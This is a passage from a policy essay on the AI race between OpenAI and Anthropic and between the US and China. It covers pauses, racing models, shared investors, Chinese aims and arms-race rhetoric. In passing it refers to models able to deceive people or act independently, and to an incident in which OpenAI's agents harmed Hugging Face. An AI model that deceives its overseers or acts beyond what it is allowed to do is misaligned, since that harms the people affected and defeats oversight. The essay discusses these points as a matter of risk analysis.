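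If Bessent's version is accurate, the agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but neither the agreement nor the statement limits how fast a country may develop AI.

### Does slowing down help safety research?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view that a country should rush to build AGI before its competitors. People who hold that view usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

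Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this understates the danger, because the winner would also suffer most of the disasters that racing makes more likely. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think any opponent is certain to, and a country can influence what its opponent does.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose researchers need eight months with a new generation of models to learn how to make it safe. They would finish only half the work before having to move on if a new generation arrived every four months, but would have two months to spare if one arrived every ten.

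Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the main counter-argument, that safety research depends on having advanced models. Results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger ones can do some of the research themselves. If better models cut the work in the example from eight months to four, the researchers could keep up with the faster race.

That is a good argument against stopping before a useful model exists, but a weaker one against waiting after it is built, when researchers have the model and more time to study it. Amodei takes a similar position. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't deceive people or act independently to any significant degree. Now that models can, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

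In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small. He thinks it would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If his estimate is right, even a perfect agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not provide enough time.

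### The price of going slowly

The most common objection to a pause is that it hands the lead to a rival. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

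The actual loss is probably smaller. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers would also have fewer new models to copy.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained in November that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. This is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The outside evaluators that both companies have agreed to could reduce it if they were allowed to share what they saw.

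Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it gave details of the delay, but this is poor evidence that pausing costs a company little. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day, and investors had known about a delay since October.

Other critics suspect that pacing would help the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only the richest developers can afford to follow would let those developers write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies. But a newcomer would still face the full cost of following the rules once it reached the frontier, just when it started to threaten the leaders, and it would have less experience with regulators than they do.

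The waiting period would burden Anthropic too, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. That doesn't disprove the suspicion, because an established company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Salop and Scheffman showed. But if Le Pogam is right, OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain at the expense of newcomers, which is closer to a cartel than to mutual weakening.

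### Applying the four tests

Neither the incidents nor the pauses were aimed at weakening a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to test and train their own models, and each pause gave the other company more time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic's claim in August that its guardrails made a pause unnecessary may have been meant to embarrass OpenAI, but it did no obvious damage.

They also don't meet the third-party criterion, because Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents and neither rival was using it against the other. The companies also didn't turn to indirect methods out of fear of retaliation.

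Both companies were set back by their own mistakes. OpenAI lost weeks of training and an October release, and it now has to spend more on monitoring. Anthropic interrupted some of its training and later delayed its next model. Neither has quantified its losses. The precautions may save both from a much more damaging accident.

Whether the rivals left each other worse off depends on whether competition made them careless. If it did, the incidents would be a case of rivals weakening each other without meaning to, much as racing harms both sides in Abraham and colleagues' model. OpenAI and Anthropic would then each gain if the other were more careful, so each would have a selfish reason to help with the other's safety work, as they did with the tests of 2025.

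## Whether there are really two rivals

The Cold War comparison assumes two rivals that have little to do with each other, answer to no higher authority and want the same prize. OpenAI and Anthropic do want much the same prize, but they have other strong competitors, share investors and suppliers, and are subject to the same courts. The United States and China come closer to a two-party contest with no higher authority, but it is less clear that they want the same prize.

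### When a third competitor shares the gain

In a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two AI races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. He allows that the number of companies could be "perhaps just two" or as many as a dozen. The number matters because a company gains less from harming a rival when other companies pick up some of the rival's customers.

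Suppose firms A and B split a market worth $100 billion a year in profit. For $8 billion, A can lock up suppliers that B needs, reducing B's market share by ten percentage points. All ten points go to A because there are no other sellers, so A ends up $2 billion ahead. Now suppose that A and B have 40% each and a third firm, C, has 20%. If B's lost customers divide between A and C in proportion to their market shares, A gets only two-thirds of them. The table shows the change in each firm's profit, in billions of dollars.

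| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, A attacks | +2.0 | −10.0 | – |
| Two firms, both attack | −8.0 | −8.0 | – |
| Three firms, A attacks | −1.3 | −10.0 | +3.3 |
| Three firms, both attack | −11.3 | −11.3 | +6.7 |

With two firms this is a prisoner's dilemma, but with a third firm, A loses by attacking B even if B never retaliates, and loses more if B does. Mutual sabotage would hurt A and B more than it would with only two firms, but neither has a reason to start it.

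In this example, A would gain from the attack only if it won at least 80% of the customers B lost. That is possible if A and B sell close substitutes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their programming tools. But Google has also gained customers' spending while the two competed. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Google's share of business spending on language models rose from 7% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

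Third competitors don't discourage heavy spending, however. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could carry on. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Most of those programmes have far too few chips to catch the leaders, but a truce would still have to cover more than two companies.

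The United States and China dominate AI much more than any two companies do. Together they had 88% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had predicted many AI arms races among many countries, rather than a single race between these two, on the grounds that AI is software with a wide range of uses. That may still prove right for military applications, but the best models have needed so much hardware that few countries can compete. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) expects many other governments to keep dealing with both powers, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects some to build their own systems.

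### Shared investors and suppliers

Few American investors had money in the Soviet Union. By contrast, several of the largest companies behind OpenAI and Anthropic have invested in both, or sell to both. These are the main ties that the companies announced or that court filings revealed:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Stake of about 27% and a $250bn cloud order (October 2025) | Investment of up to $5bn and a $30bn cloud order (November 2025) |
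| Amazon | $38bn cloud order (November 2025) and investment of up to $50bn (February 2026) | $8bn invested by late 2024; a main cloud provider |
| Nvidia | $30bn investment (February 2026); supplies chips | Investment of up to $10bn (November 2025); supplies chips |
| Google | Has sold it cloud services since 2025, amount undisclosed | Stake of about 14% (early 2025) and an order for up to a million AI chips (October 2025) |

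Some of these sums depend on conditions, and later share sales will have changed the percentages.

An investor with similar stakes in both companies gains nothing when one takes business from the other. At the valuations of the time, Nvidia's investments would have bought it roughly 3% of each. If a hostile campaign had added $20 billion to OpenAI's value and taken $60 billion from Anthropic's, Nvidia would have lost about $1.2 billion overall. Microsoft also invested in both but was far from neutral, because it held 27% of OpenAI and its $5 billion would have bought only about 1.5% of Anthropic. It would have lost money overall only if Anthropic lost more than $18 in value for every $1 OpenAI gained.

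If Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing, Microsoft would lose a large customer and part of its investment, and might have less money to spend on OpenAI. OpenAI could benefit by renting the empty data centres cheaply, but a failure big enough to frighten lenders would probably make it harder for both companies to borrow and build.

Shared suppliers have good reason to oppose sabotage, because they want both customers to survive. They have much less reason to oppose an expensive race, because they receive much of the spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic buy more computing power than they need, their suppliers will profit as long as the two companies keep paying.

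The two companies also draw on the same people. Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, the most important AI research is done by a small circle of scientists, many with the same mentors, who keep recruiting from each other's laboratories. Researchers who move take ideas with them, which makes it hard for either company to keep a lead through secrecy alone.

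### Two companies under one government

Unlike the Cold War superpowers, rival companies are subject to courts that can enforce rulings against them. In September 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A company that can sue has less need to retaliate on its own, and one that breaks into a rival's systems risks prosecution. Competition law also limits what a dominant company can do to shut out rivals, such as signing exclusive contracts with suppliers.

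A government can also slow rivals down together. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, gives an example from finance in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Trading firms competed to trade faster, which contributed to sudden crashes, so regulators introduced automatic halts that stop everybody at once, and no firm loses its place by stopping. Competition law makes it risky for OpenAI and Anthropic to arrange something similar privately. Congress could do it for them, but nobody could do it for the United States and China.

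But the American government is itself competing with China, and officials often cite that contest as a reason not to restrain companies. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should minimise rules that might slow its own developers. According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, companies and security officials have used the same argument against competition and privacy rules. Competition with China can therefore stop the government from limiting the rivalry between companies, even though it is the institution best placed to do so.

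### What China is trying to do

In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans often take this to mean that China wants to build AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, rejects that reading in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. He thinks that China is pursuing long-term development and that American companies are the ones racing to AGI.

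Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects much of the evidence for his view. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI across industries, partly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. A state-led AGI project would probably need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so. China's main economic planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine.

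Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described superintelligence as the ultimate goal, and his company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Some signs suggest that the government, too, sees AI as more than another industrial tool. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 1 trillion yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

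The absence of a Chinese state project is weaker evidence against a two-sided race than it may seem, because private companies are leading the American effort too. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic were racing without one.

Low spending is also hard to interpret. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba, and Chinese companies may spend less because they can't get enough chips or money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for them. That explains their current strategy, but not what they would do with more chips.

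Some Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots could be a way to pursue AGI, even though it looks like industrial policy.

The sceptics about a Chinese race are a fairly small group. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Their agreement shouldn't count as several independent confirmations, though they rely mostly on public documents that anyone can check. They limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public.

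American aims are not much clearer. One White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's leading AI official, defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States allowed sales of H200 chips to China, which a government determined to win a race to AGI would be unlikely to do. But they wrote in October 2026, a month before the rule on rented chips, and that rule is much better evidence of racing.

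The evidence fits the view that the Chinese government mainly wants AI used in factories and offices, while some Chinese companies would like to build AGI if they could. In that case, both countries could get much of what they want, with the United States leading in the most capable models and China leading in the use of cheaper ones. That would be harder if either country came to believe that whichever had the best model could dominate the other.

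### Is it an arms race?

Scharre makes the most precise argument against the label "arms race". He uses a definition that the war scholar Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, in which two comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending historically grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes 20 to 25%.

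Military AI falls far short of this definition, according to Scharre. One estimate put AI research at $5 billion of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion in 2020, about 0.7%. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described the contest as an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organisation learns to use the technology.

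The result depends on which spending counts. Transformer, using a narrower count than Scharre's, reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That growth of about 31% a year is well above Wallace's threshold, but Wallace measured whole military budgets. Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does, mostly not on weapons, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that they do it for profit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending has grown much faster than 10% a year, but much of it meets customer demand, so it doesn't clearly pass the part of Wallace's test about pressure from a rival.

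Heather Roff made a related objection in a 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that the label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and most of its uses have nothing to do with war. Falling behind in such a technology can still be serious. Scharre notes that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7%. But a country that builds factories or hospitals with AI gains from them whatever its rival does, whereas missiles that only cancel out a rival's missiles leave both countries poorer.

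Scharre still thinks the competition can do harm. He calls it a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Before and during the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much advantage. Militaries could similarly hand more decisions to AI to keep up with each other's speed, until their leaders could no longer control a war. The rivals would then have weakened each other, even without unusual spending.

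He also worries that militaries will rush. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the American military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the accident is good evidence that rushing can kill people, but not that foreign competition causes militaries to rush.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the label for a different reason. She concedes that people at AI companies are clearly racing, but argues that going fast may not serve even their selfish interests. The winner might get a system it can't control, rather than the usable weapon it would get from an ordinary arms race.

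People who defend the label usually start with how much the winner would gain. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expects AI to be at the front of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a rivalry between a rising power and an established one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further, arguing that AGI would give the first country to build it an overwhelming advantage, whereas nuclear weapons produced a stalemate. It argues that both countries would therefore launch unsafe systems for fear that the other would build AGI first.

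This reply is strong if AGI would let one country disarm another, which Fearon doubts. It also assumes that Beijing already thinks this way, and China's published plans offer little evidence of this. The two governments' actions since Scharre wrote give defenders better evidence. Rhodium describes American technology controls and Chinese retaliation as a snowball, with each side looking for new leverage as the other tightens its restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that military AI "is going to be a race". If an arms race only requires each side to build up in response to the other, chips and military AI may well qualify, whatever happens with AGI.

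### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. They worried that racing would lead developers to cut corners on safety and would make conflict more likely, and they looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh was arguing that the US-China race for dominance was largely a fiction that brought investment, lighter regulation and influence to the people promoting it. Transformer gives several examples. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned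 that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. China did set a goal of leading the world in AI, and its companies' models have come close to the best American ones. But warning of a race can also help cause one. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when the shared cost of acceleration is 30, a country should hold back only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. Suppose American officials are 80% confident that China will hold back, and a campaign about the race lowers that to 50%. They should now accelerate, even though China has changed nothing. China then has good reason to accelerate too, and the campaign appears to have been right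 all along. In a prisoner's dilemma, the campaign would make no difference, because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does.

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States was already building many more. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author draw the general lesson that such fears are often overblown and can lead a country to arm in ways that don't suit its actual situation.

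There is less evidence that talk alone has changed Chinese policy. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. China's restrictions on minerals and chips are much better documented than this single remark, and they were a response to American controls rather than to speeches. Talk may still have contributed indirectly by helping to produce those controls, since Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials and researchers who were worried about advanced AI.

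Governments can also act in ways that make the story less believable. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share methods for keeping AI under control, even with China, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The superpowers remained enemies, but neither wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident.
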